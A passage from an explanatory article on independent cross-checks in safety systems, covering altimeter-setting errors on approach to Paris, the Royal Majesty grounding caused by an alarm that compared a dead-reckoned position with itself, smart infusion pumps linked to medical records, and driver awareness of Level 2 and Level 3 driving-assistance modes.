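Crews had therefore corrected more than two thirds of the discrepancies before 1,000 feet, although some had probably just been slow to change the setting. Only 43 of the remaining 2,312 disappeared after that, so checks close to the ground corrected very few errors. The study counted a difference of 2 hPa, or about 55 feet, as significant, so these totals do not show how many aircraft were in as much danger as the one at Paris.

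According to ICAO's account of the study, the two main types of error DSNA found were forgetting to change from the standard setting and a difference of exactly 10 hPa. Both occurred on ILS approaches as well as barometric ones. On an ILS approach, the radio beam keeps the aircraft on the right path even if the altimeter is wrong, so crews can land safely without discovering the mistake. BEA thinks the widespread use of ILS helped hide the danger for a long time.

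The 10 hPa error is partly a result of the unit used for pressure in Europe. Controllers in the United States use inches of mercury, where 1001 and 1011 hPa are 29.56 and 29.85. These numbers differ in two digits, so they are harder to confuse. An error of one in the first decimal place shifts the altitude by roughly 100 feet, much less than a 10 hPa error does.

### Changes since the incident

Some of the proposed remedies were old. In 2009 EASA issued guidance for controllers to confirm the QNH with the crew before a barometric approach. It later moved most of the guidance into binding regulations and withdrew the original, but the rules for air traffic control did not include this confirmation. EUROCONTROL's 2010 draft had also proposed that tower controllers repeat the QNH when a crew first calls them. In 2022 the tower at Charles de Gaulle normally gave the QNH only when a pilot asked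 for it or had to go around.

In its bulletin after the incident, EASA advised providers to consider repeating the QNH with the approach clearance or at first contact with the tower. It also recommended tools that use the transmitted pressure setting, where existing systems allow this. Britain's CAA asked that pilots and controllers be trained on both the minimum altitude warning and the NATS tool.

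BEA's *updated Airbus SOPS post occurrence* (2024) records that Airbus revised its manuals in November 2022, including the instructions for checking distances against altitudes on this type of approach. BEA also urged pilots to compare the QNH they receive from a controller with another source. This check takes little effort and would have exposed the error at Paris, but busy pilots have to remember to do it.

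BEA issued six recommendations in July 2022 to the airline and to air traffic control at Charles de Gaulle, and six more with the final report in July 2024. The later six cover ground systems that detect wrong settings, terrain warnings in aircraft, controller training, DSNA's safety management and the general risks of barometric approaches.

The last of the six concerns a European regulation that will largely end the routine use of basic ILS approaches from 6 June 2030. Satellites can also provide suitably equipped aircraft with vertical guidance that does not depend on the altimeter setting. In early 2023, only 3% of aircraft on scheduled flights in Europe were declared able to use it. Without a change of direction, BEA expects many flights that now use ILS to switch to barometric approaches, and safety on approach to decline substantially.

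## The Royal Majesty and an alarm that compared a position with itself

At Paris the co-pilot's altitude checks kept matching because the autopilot was flying by the same wrongly set altimeter. A navigation alarm on the cruise ship Royal Majesty had a similar weakness. In June 1995 the ship's satellite receiver lost its antenna connection and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The alarm compared this estimate with another from the same instruments, so it did not sound for about 33 hours, while the ship drifted 17 nautical miles off its route and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts.

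### From Bermuda to the shoal

The ship left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable began to separate from its connector 52 minutes after departure, and from about 13:12 the receiver had no usable satellite signal. The cable ran unprotected across the bridge roof, where crew members sometimes walked, but investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose.

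The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the movement measured by the speed log and compass. This did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest, almost at right angles to its course. The drift averaged only half a knot (17 miles in 33 hours).

At 22:25 on 10 June the ship grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and tugs pulled it free the next day. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

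### What the alarm compared

The autopilot, a NACOS 25 made by the German company STN Atlas, had an internal monitor for the position it received. The monitor worked in a repeating cycle:

1. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position from the speed log and the compass.
2. It compared the result with the position from the GPS receiver.
3. If the two were within a set distance, 200 metres on this voyage, it accepted the receiver's position, corrected the course and continued its own calculation from there.
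4. If they were further apart, it sounded a loud alarm and displayed a position warning.

This is a reasonable check as long as the receiver uses satellites, because a satellite position and a dead-reckoned one have different sources. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, the two calculations were

receiver's position = previous position + movement according to log and compass

autopilot's estimate = previous position + movement according to log and compass

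The difference was close to zero, and the drift appeared in neither line. The crew could set the alarm's limit anywhere from 10 to 990 metres, but even 10 metres would probably not have helped. If the alarm had used the ship's true position for comparison, the difference would have passed 200 metres after about 13 minutes at the average rate of drift.

A second alarm was supposed to sound if the ship strayed from its programmed track, but it also took the ship's position from the receiver. The autopilot was steering to keep that position on the track, so this alarm had no deviation to detect either.

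The dead-reckoning function was meant as a backup, but it kept the position alarm from sounding. In tests after the accident, a receiver with no satellite signal and no speed or heading input kept sending its last position unchanged. STN Atlas's designers had expected a lost signal to produce either an unchanging position or blank data, and the autopilot would have reacted to either.

| State of the receiver | Position it sends | Autopilot's response |
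|---|---|---|
| Satellites available | Satellite position | No alarm |
| Satellite signal disturbed | Position that jumps about | Usually an alarm |
| No satellites, no speed or heading | Last position, unchanged | Alarm, according to STN Atlas |
| No satellites, speed and heading connected | Dead-reckoned position | No alarm |

Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, had programmed it to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid, but the receiver still identified itself as a GPS device. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the validity mark, because its designers assumed that a device identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions. The industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning in the message that gave a receiver's mode. STN Atlas also expected a different backup, because the shipyard project had told it that Loran-C, a radio navigation system with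 transmitters on land, would take over when GPS failed.

### Two small abbreviations in the chart room

The receiver's own screen showed the change of mode correctly. It displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite solution. The screen was 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, and each abbreviation was about one-sixth the size of the position digits, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. The position digits looked the same in both modes.

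The receiver also chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably couldn't hear the chirp. Raytheon had provided a switch for connecting a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The console gave no visible sign when its display changed from satellite to dead-reckoned positions.

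Distance doesn't fully explain why the officers missed the abbreviations, because they read the ship's coordinates from this same screen every hour to plot its position on a paper chart. By their own account, then, they must have looked at the screen more than 30 times after the antenna failed. They knew what SOL and DR meant and had seen both before, but all of them testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage. This resembles the case of the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, except that the officers were looking at the screen to read the coordinates beside the label.

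The officers' experience with the position alarm may have contributed. Disturbed satellite signals had often made the map on the radar screen jump, and the alarm usually sounded when this happened. The NTSB thinks they had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver's status. They may also have grown used to seeing SOL and DR appear for a few minutes and go away.

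Another clue came from a printer at the back of the bridge, which recorded the course and speed from the GPS receiver. After the failure, the printed course alternated between 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°. Anyone who compared the printout with the compass could have seen that something was wrong.

### Loran-C, depth, radar and buoys

The officers had several sources that did not depend on the GPS antenna. The Loran-C receiver was working, and after the grounding it showed the ship's actual position. But the receiver was also in the chart room, and the autopilot could use and display the position from only one receiver at a time. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed and did not use it to check GPS.

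The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. His account is harder to explain because, if the drift was steady, the true position at 17:00 should have been about 14 miles west-southwest of the GPS position. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

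| Independent source | What it could have shown | Why it did not expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | A position many miles from the GPS position | The officers did not cross-check it properly |
| Depth sounder | Far shallower water than on the planned route | Its alarm was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres, and the second officer did not call up the depth on the console |
| Radar | Nantucket, less than 10 miles away | The second officer had set the range to 6 miles, and the other radar was off |
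| Buoys and lights | Marks that did not belong to the planned route | The officers misidentified a buoy and disregarded lights |

The depth alarm could have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding if it had been set to the usual 3 metres under the keel.

The chief officer misidentified the buoy partly through bad luck. He expected to pass the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 a radar target appeared where he expected it and matched the buoy's symbol on the radar map. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably the AR buoy, 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248°. By the time he passed it at 19:20, the ship had drifted about 15 miles in almost the same direction, so the wrong buoy was nearly where he expected BA to be relative to the ship. The radar picture was an independent measurement,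 but he interpreted it using a map that had shifted with the GPS error.

The next buoy did not appear, but the second officer told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible to ships in the lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

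The master visited the bridge repeatedly and checked the ship's progress on the paper chart and the radar map. This put a second person on the task, but both displays used the GPS position. He also asked about both buoys, which was a better check because it required evidence from outside the ship, but the answers he got were wrong. Just before the grounding, after the ship had swerved unexpectedly, he switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket.

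### The Board's findings and the later standards

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

Some of the recommendations concerned seamanship, such as using landmarks and depth soundings to verify the position. The ones for designers were more specific:

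- An integrated bridge should have several independent position receivers, compare them and alert the crew to significant differences.
- It should detect invalid position data and tell the crew.
- A receiver's alarm should continue until somebody silences it.
- The data standard should have an explicit way to identify dead-reckoned positions.
- Engineers should analyse how each component can fail, both during design and after the installation is final.

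The Board also found that the status of critical equipment should be visible from the console. It thought comparing GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the accident, and a rough calculation supports this. The two normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm might have been set to ignore differences below 2 miles. Even if the Loran-C error hid a mile of the drift, that alarm would have sounded after about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

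In 1997 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was still reviewing a draft standard for integrated bridges. Its later standards cover much of what was missing on the Royal Majesty. Under the 2004 standard, bridge displays should indicate the source and validity of their information. The 2006 standard for electronic charts requires an alarm when the position input is lost, and recommends a second independent position source where possible. Under the 2007 standard, integrated navigation systems should automatically compare independent sources where available, and give a warning if the comparison fails or can't be made. These standards apply to equipment installed after particular dates, so older bridges need not meet all of them.

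### An alarm that the officers acknowledged

In 2023, the ferry Marco Polo ran aground in Sweden even though alarms had sounded. It was sailing overnight from Trelleborg to Karlshamn with 75 people on board. At 02:00 on 22 October, as one officer was handing over the watch to another, a fault in a GPS receiver set off several alarms. The electronic chart and one of the radars switched to dead reckoning, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025).

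The alarms recurred for about ten minutes. The crew acknowledged all of them but took no further action. The departing officer knew the receiver had lost its signal, but assumed that his colleague also knew and would deal with it. The new officer thought the problem affected only one radar. A second GPS receiver was working, and the crew could have selected it with a switch at the chart table.

The ship drifted west and passed the island of Hanö on the wrong side. At 05:13 it scraped over a shoal, slowing from 17 knots to 9. The master came to the bridge and checked the electronic chart, which showed the ship on its route. A radar showed the same calculated position in a different colour, labelled "Dead Reckoned". Eleven minutes later the ship ran aground again and stuck, and heavy fuel oil leaked into the bay.

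Even then the crew thought they were drifting in deep water. When the master called the Swedish rescue centre at 06:24, the operator looked up the ship's track in a system that follows ships by their radio transmissions. The track showed the ship on a shoal. The master replied that his chart showed water 30 metres deep. In a second call, at 06:49, the operator asked him to check the position on a paper chart, and he realised his electronic chart was wrong.

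The operator's display had a different source, since the fault evidently did not affect the track, and he had not spent the night looking at the ship's chart. But he examined the track only after the ship had called for help. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority attributed the accident to inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS, and criticised the crew's reliance on a single method. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) advises officers to check the position immediately if a dead-reckoning notice appears; here, two radar distances would have been enough for that check.

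A receiver can also send wrong positions without losing its signal. In May 2022, one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar did this, probably because of an antenna fault, and the ship came within 200 metres of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, 2024). Comparing the positions from the three units could have exposed the error.

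Deliberate interference is harder to detect this way, because false satellite signals can mislead several receivers at once. Analysts suspect this happened to the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Its owner had not publicly confirmed any spoofing when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Loran-C would have provided an independent comparison, but the United States shut down its transmitters in 2010. Near a coast, officers can still compare the satellite position with radar distances and water depth.

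## Infusion pumps compared with the doctor's order

A nurse who doubts an infusion pump's settings can check them against the doctor's written order. Observers who compared running pumps with the orders found many differences that the pumps' safety software had not stopped. A second nurse can look for these differences, or the pump can send its settings to the patient's electronic record, where other staff may notice a mismatch. Hospitals can also send the order straight to the pump, which removes the typing that causes many mismatches but copies any mistake in the order.

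### What the drug library checks

An infusion pump pushes fluid from a bag or syringe into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also contains a drug library, a list of drugs with standard concentrations and dose limits, which each hospital adapts to its own wards. The nurse selects the type of ward and the drug, then enters the dose and, for many drugs, the patient's weight. The pump calculates the rate:

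rate = dose × weight ÷ concentration

In an invented example, a doctor orders 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a 70-kilogram patient. That is 5 × 70 × 60 = 21,000 micrograms an hour. If the bag contains 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the pump has to deliver 13.1 millilitres an hour.

Suppose the library has a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 20 for this drug. A nurse who types 50 by mistake exceeds the hard limit and has to enter the dose again. If she types 15, the pump warns her, but she can override a soft limit. If she types 8, the infusion starts without an alert, even though the patient receives 60% more than the doctor ordered.

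The library is an internal monitor that compares the dose with a permitted range. PSQH's *Smart Pumps, BCMA, and EMRs* points out that such a pump has no information about what the physician ordered for the patient. ECRI's *What Is Infusion Pump Integration, and Which Models Offer It?* lists two kinds of error that libraries miss: choosing the wrong drug, and entering a wrong dose that stays within the limits. *Enhancing DERS through smart pump EMR integration*, from the pump manufacturer BD, gives examples from a ten-hospital study. An antibiotic ran at 25 millilitres an hour instead of the 200 ordered, and a pump set for morphine was delivering hydromorphone, a stronger opioid.

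A wrong weight is harder to see. If the nurse in the example enters 100 kilograms, the pump runs at 18.75 millilitres an hour and the patient receives about 7.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The screen still shows the ordered dose of 5, so the library will not trigger an alert and a colleague who checks only the dose will find nothing wrong.

Nurses can also bypass the library by using the pump's basic mode, or override the library's soft limits. Nurses at a children's hospital and a smaller sister site in Kentucky overrode 73% of 32,422 alerts in six months of 2020 (VanHorn, Harris and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of the Effect of Smart Pump Interoperability on Infusion Errors*). More than 60% of those overrides took less than two seconds.

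### Comparing running pumps with orders

To find the errors that remain, researchers have sent observers through wards to compare each running infusion with the order and the hospital's rules. Schnock, Dykes and colleagues did this in ten American hospitals (*The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, 2017). Lyons, Furniss and colleagues used a similar method in 16 English hospital trusts (*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, 2018). Both teams rated the severity of errors on a standard scale. In the table, "potentially harmful" describes errors at least serious enough to need extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm.

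| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 478 | 1,326 |
| Infusions | 1,164 | 2,008 |
| Infusions with an error | 60% | 11.5% |
| Infusions with a discrepancy | No separate category | 53.0% |
| Potentially harmful errors | 5 (0.4% of infusions) | 23 (1.1% of infusions) |

Most of the gap between 60% and 11.5% comes from how the two teams defined an error. The American observers included violations of hospital policy, such as incomplete labels. Schnock's *Intravenous medication errors related to smart infusion pumps* breaks down 1,402 errors in a sample of 972 medications from the same project. Two thirds were missing or incomplete labels on bags and tubing. Only 50 were wrong rates and 22 were wrong doses.

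The English team classed minor or deliberate departures from the order or the rules as discrepancies. Some infusions had both an error and a discrepancy, so the share with at least one was between 53% and 64.5%. The American figure of 60% falls within that range.

Differences in labelling do not fully explain the two studies' different results. Leaving out policy violations, the American team still found 492 errors that reached the patient without causing harm, or 42 for every 100 infusions. Bypassing the smart pump was among the most common of these errors. Lyons and colleagues instead counted all 67 cases of a bypassed or misused drug library, and about half of the wrong infusion rates, as discrepancies. The English observers also worked in the hospitals they were inspecting, so they may have overlooked poor practice they were used to.

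The American hospitals had a higher error rate, but a smaller share of their errors were potentially harmful. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to danger. One study found only five potentially harmful errors and the other found 23, which is too few to conclude that American infusions were safer.

In the English study, infusions on smart pumps had an error rate of 10.3%, against 10.8% on other pumps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason the rates were so close is that staff used the drug library for only 356 of the 640 smart-pump infusions (56%). A third of the infusions had no suitable entry, and staff did not always use the entries that existed. But error rates did not differ significantly between infusions that used the library and those that didn't, so completing the libraries might not have helped much. Many of the errors were of kinds that dose limits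 can't detect, such as fluids running without any order. The study was also too small to show whether smart pumps prevent rare, severe overdoses.

Eight of the 12 most serious wrong rates occurred in infusions that ran by gravity, with a clamp on the tube to control the flow. These infusions used no pump, so a display of pump settings could not have revealed the errors.

Some mismatches were harmless or even correct. One nurse ran a cancer drug at 290 millilitres an hour instead of the prescribed 250 because the prepared bag contained more fluid than the order assumed, and the higher rate would deliver the drug over the intended time. In another case, nurses undermined the purpose of an unusual order because they assumed it was a mistake. A doctor had prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were failing, but the nurses gave it in under five minutes, as they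 usually did. They had not read the patient's notes, which gave the reason for the slow infusion.

### A second nurse at the bedside

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. The second nurse is an independent reader, and she also has an independent reference if she opens the order and works out the rate herself. If her colleague reads out the rate and asks her to confirm it, she has neither the order nor her own calculation to compare it with. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that practice varies between these extremes, so two signatures do not prove that two people checked. Nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, had no free colleague, or believed the check was unnecessary.

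*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors more than single checks. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the nurses checked independently, so a lack of benefit could mean either that the procedure was ineffective or that staff did not follow it. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people tend to check less when they know a partner is checking too.

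*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how hard it is to learn from simple comparisons. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug, although they should have reported the most errors if the checks were responsible for the difference. Differences in how openly units report errors, or in how sick their patients are, could explain the pattern better.

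Double checks also take up two nurses' time for each drug. In the most serious error in the English study, an antibiotic at twice the proper concentration was running too fast by gravity. The rules required a double check, but nobody had signed for one. The patient developed pain and red lumps along the arm.

### Sending the pump's settings to the record

A networked pump can report its drug, dose and rate to the patient's electronic record. A doctor or pharmacist elsewhere in the hospital can then compare the selected setting with the order, much as a London controller compares a selected altitude with her clearance. But if someone has entered the wrong weight or hung the wrong bag, the record will contain the same error as the pump.

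In an Australian intensive care unit, a pharmacist reviewed the differences between 1,727 infusions and their orders and judged that 360, or 21%, differed unintentionally. The figures come from a review, *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025). Ni, Lingren and colleagues combined pump records with prescribing data to detect errors, because the patient's record depends heavily on what staff type into it (*Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, 2020).

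A researcher comparing the two records has time and a reason to look for differences, while a busy doctor has to notice the number among many others. The studies in the Borrelli review counted errors before and after hospitals linked their pumps, but did not measure how often a doctor or pharmacist caught a wrong setting by reading the record.

The value can also be out of date. In the system introduced by three San Diego hospitals, a nurse had to review and sign off the pump's data before it entered the record. If the nurse took an hour to do this, anyone relying on the record would learn of a wrong rate an hour late. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, found that documentation errors there hardly changed, at 5.1 per 100 infusions before the link and 4.1 after.

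### Sending the order to the pump

The same connection can also send the order from the record to the pump, which hospitals call autoprogramming. The nurse scans barcodes on the pump and the bag, and the record sends the ordered drug, dose and rate. She then checks the values on the pump's screen and starts the infusion. The drug library still applies its limits, and the nurse can't mistype a dose that the system has filled in.

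Skog and colleagues compared 350 infusions before the change with 367 about a year later. Errors of all kinds fell by 16%, from 114.6 to 96.5 per 100 infusions. In their conclusion, they call this a reduction in administration errors, but those fell by 21%, from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, and that drop was not statistically significant. Errors with high-risk drugs fell by almost half, which was significant.

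Some of the improvement must have had a cause other than autoprogramming. Infusions of expired drugs fell from 11 to 2, although autoprogramming does not check expiry dates. Skog and colleagues suggest that staff had become more careful generally. Wrong rates and wrong doses, which autoprogramming should prevent, fell only from 21 to 16.

After the change, nurses still programmed 111 of the 367 infusions by hand. Comparing the two groups gives a somewhat better idea of the effect.

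| Error after the change | By hand, 111 infusions | Autoprogrammed, 256 infusions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate | 5 (4.5%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Wrong dose | 4 (3.6%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| Wrong library entry | 3 (2.7%) | 7 (2.7%) |

The numbers are small, and nurses may have used manual entry for the more awkward orders, but the results fit the idea that the link prevents typing errors but doesn't help staff choose the right library entry. The study could not show an effect on potentially harmful errors, because it found only one before the change and none after. If 1.1% of infusions have such an error, as in England, a study would need roughly 4,200 infusions in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half.

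The Australian unit reported a much larger improvement, with the share of infusions that unintentionally differed from the order falling from 21% to 2% within a few months. The link had more to correct there because the unit counted wrong start and end times as well as wrong rates, and because intensive care staff have more reasons to adjust a pump by hand.

### What a fall in alerts means

The largest studies use the pumps' own logs, which record alerts rather than errors. *Impact of Smart Pump Integration with Electronic Medical Records on Safety Events* (Afaq, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.33 million infusions in six Texas hospitals. VanHorn and colleagues compared the six months before pumps were linked to medical records with the six months after, with more than 140,000 infusions in each period.

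| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Texas: hard-limit alerts per 10,000 infusions | 179 | 89 |
| Texas: soft-limit alerts per 10,000 infusions | 2,918 | 2,030 |
| Kentucky: alerts per 10,000 infusions (calculated) | 2,252 | 504 |
| Kentucky: share of alerts that nurses overrode | 73% | 70.6% |
| Kentucky: high-risk overrides | 5,851 | 207 |

The fall in high-risk overrides is impressive, and some of the errors behind the alerts were serious. Nurses in Kentucky had sometimes programmed a stomach drug as a continuous infusion instead of a short one, which would have given children a hundred times the intended dose. The link eliminated these entries. Nurses then had fewer alerts to dismiss, but they did not read them more carefully. They still overrode about the same share of those that remained, mostly within two seconds.

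An alert count can also fall because a hospital widens its limits, and hospitals often revise their drug libraries when they link them to the record. VanHorn and colleagues acknowledge that their library changed throughout the study. The count also excludes wrong doses within the limits, which are the kind of error hospitals wanted the link to prevent.

In the Texas data, autoprogrammed infusions had 45 hard-limit alerts per 10,000, compared with 139 for manually programmed infusions in the same period. However, nurses had to program some drugs by hand because the link did not support them. Among supported drugs, the manual rate was 67, which reduces the apparent benefit from a factor of three to 1.5, although soft-limit alerts still differed by a factor of three.

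Autoprogramming reduces work at the bedside. In *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records*, a 2026 article by the same Texas group, it took 1.6 steps on average, compared with 3.3 by hand, and nurses resolved soft-limit alerts in about half the time. Yet they used it for only 53% of infusions. The review *Beyond Human Error* warns that staff may bypass a linked system if it is slower than typing, and autoprogramming may be slower in some cases even though it takes fewer steps on average. The link also creates work away from the bedside. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes a health system in the American Midwest that assigned a nurse to monitor how staff used the link.

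None of these studies was a controlled trial. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five studies of linked pumps and rated all five at serious risk of bias. Each compared a hospital's results with its own earlier results. Borrelli and colleagues found only three studies that had measured errors reaching patients, and none had measured harm. Manufacturers also have ties to much of this research. BD paid for the San Diego study and employs everyone who wrote the Borrelli review, while its competitor Baxter funded one of the Texas researchers. Autoprogramming probably prevents many typing errors, but how many injuries it prevents is unknown.

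### When the order itself is wrong

Once the record fills in the pump's settings, the selected setting is a copy of the order. A nurse who compares them is, like the Royal Majesty's alarm, comparing two values from the same source. She can still catch a failure in the transfer, but not a mistake in the order.

This happened repeatedly in Kentucky with albumin, a blood protein. Doctors treating a kidney disorder wanted it to run for more than two hours, but they were not used to specifying a duration, and the record filled in a default of 30 minutes. The pump would therefore deliver it at more than four times the intended rate. The order on the screen matched the setting on the pump. Nurses who programmed pumps by hand had to think about the rate, and one who knew the treatment might have questioned it.

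The record can also be out of date when the pump has the correct dose. Anaesthetists adjusted doses on the pump during surgery, and some of these changes never reached the record. When a nurse on the ward replaced the syringe, the link, which only sent doses from the record to the pump, restored the last recorded dose. This could be much lower than the dose the patient had been receiving. Sending each change from the pump back to the record would prevent this error.

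In another error, some anaesthetists selected the children's library and entered a wrong rate. That library expressed doses of the sedative propofol in milligrams per kilogram per hour, while the library for anaesthetists used micrograms per kilogram per minute. A dose of 3 in the first unit equals 50 in the second. The error resembles confusing descent angle with vertical speed in the A320's window.

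Finally, staff in Kentucky filed six reports of infusions that someone had paused and not restarted, up from none before the link. In these cases the order and the setting could both be correct while the patient received nothing. The next table compares how the checks would handle several of these errors.

| Error | Drug library | Second nurse who reads the order | Pump settings shown in the record | Order sent to the pump |
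|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse types 25 instead of 200, within the limits | Misses it | Can catch it | Can reveal it | Prevents it |
| The nurse types a hundredfold overdose | Stops it at a hard limit | Can catch it | Can reveal it | Prevents it |
| The bag contains the wrong drug | Misses it | Can catch it from the label | Hides it | Catches it only if the barcode scan does |
| The order has the wrong duration | Catches it only if the rate breaks a limit | Can catch it if she knows the treatment | Shows a match | Copies it to the pump |
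| Someone pauses the pump and forgets it | Misses it | Has usually finished checking | Can reveal it if it shows that the pump has stopped | Does not prevent it |

VanHorn and colleagues planned to bring back human checks at the points where the link had failed. Anaesthetists and intensive care nurses would compare the pump with the record whenever they handed over a patient, and nurses would double-check an infusion after a pause or a change of syringe. These checks are short and come when the pump and the record are most likely to differ. They would not catch the albumin error, because the pump and the record agreed in that case. To prevent that error, the hospital has to correct the default duration or make the doctor enter a duration.

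## Driver assistance and who knows that it is switched on

Hospitals can show a pump's settings to staff in another room, but a car usually shows its driving mode only to the people inside it. The driver has to know whether the car is steering, whether it is controlling its speed, and whether she may look away. Some drivers in road studies were wrong about this. Knowing the mode isn't always enough. In a fatal crash in Texas in 2024, the driver knew the system was on but hardly looked at the road, and the car's monitor rated him as attentive.

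### Supervised assistance and automated driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else until the car alerts her to take over. A driver reading a message with her hands off the wheel may therefore be using Level 3 properly or Level 2 dangerously.

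NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system with two modes. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson's *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025) studied a Volvo test car in Gothenburg, Sweden, that offered both Level 2 and Level 3.

| | BlueCruise, hands required | BlueCruise, hands free | Level 3 in the Gothenburg car |
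|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with suitable lane markings | Mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps | Stretches of highway with a limit of up to 80 km/h, in free-flowing traffic |
| Driver's hands | On the wheel | May be off the wheel | May be off the wheel |
| Driver's eyes | On the road | On the road | May be elsewhere |

Ford's instrument panel displays a different icon for each BlueCruise mode. The driver needs to notice when the icon changes, because the system can change mode by itself. For example, if she accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode.

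The Gothenburg car signalled mode changes with symbols and sounds, and prompted the driver when Level 3 became available. Unlike an armed autopilot mode, which takes over without further action, an available mode has to be switched on. A driver who mistook "available" for "active" would let go of the wheel too early.

### When only the steering drops out

Level 2 driver assistance combines steering and speed control, and one can stop without the other. In the Gothenburg car, the steering assistance stopped when the car could not detect the lane markings, but the speed control stayed on. This could mislead, for example, a driver who has taken her hands off the wheel at 80 km/h.

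| Moment | Steering assistance | Speed control | What the driver notices | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, clear markings | On | On | The car stays in its lane at 80 km/h | Both are on |
| Straight road, worn markings | Off | On | Almost no change, unless she sees or hears a signal | Both are on |
| A bend begins | Off | On | The car heads for the edge of the lane | Both are on, and the car will turn |
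| She grabs the wheel | Off | On | The car follows her hands and holds its speed | Perhaps that everything has switched off |

The selected, target and actual speeds all stay at 80 km/h, so a passenger who checked only those numbers would not notice that anything was wrong.

If the wheels keep pointing straight ahead, the car moves away from the centre of the lane by roughly

sideways distance = (distance travelled)² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

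A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If steering assistance stops in a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and the car continues straight, it reaches the line after about 41 metres, or 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h. BlueCruise waits five seconds before alerting a driver who looks away, and its hands-required mode waits 15 seconds before alerting a driver who applies no force to the wheel. Both delays are too long for this case, so the car has to alert the driver as soon as steering assistance stops.

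A car should preferably use a sound to tell the driver whether the automation has taken control. In the experiment in *Adaptive automation*, a bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether the automation was on. The researchers acknowledged that drivers who were busy changing a CD would have found it hard to tell whether the automation had taken control.

The driver's attempt to recover could cause a second error. In the Gothenburg car, the same button switched Level 2 on and off. If she thinks the whole system has switched off and presses the button to restart it, she will probably switch off the speed control as well.

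### Do drivers know which mode is active?

Kim and colleagues observed 16 drivers on a public highway in September 2022. All commuted by car and regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. Each drove for about 45 minutes, including roughly eight minutes at Level 3. A person hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 automation using a second set of controls. Participants said what they were thinking as they drove, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

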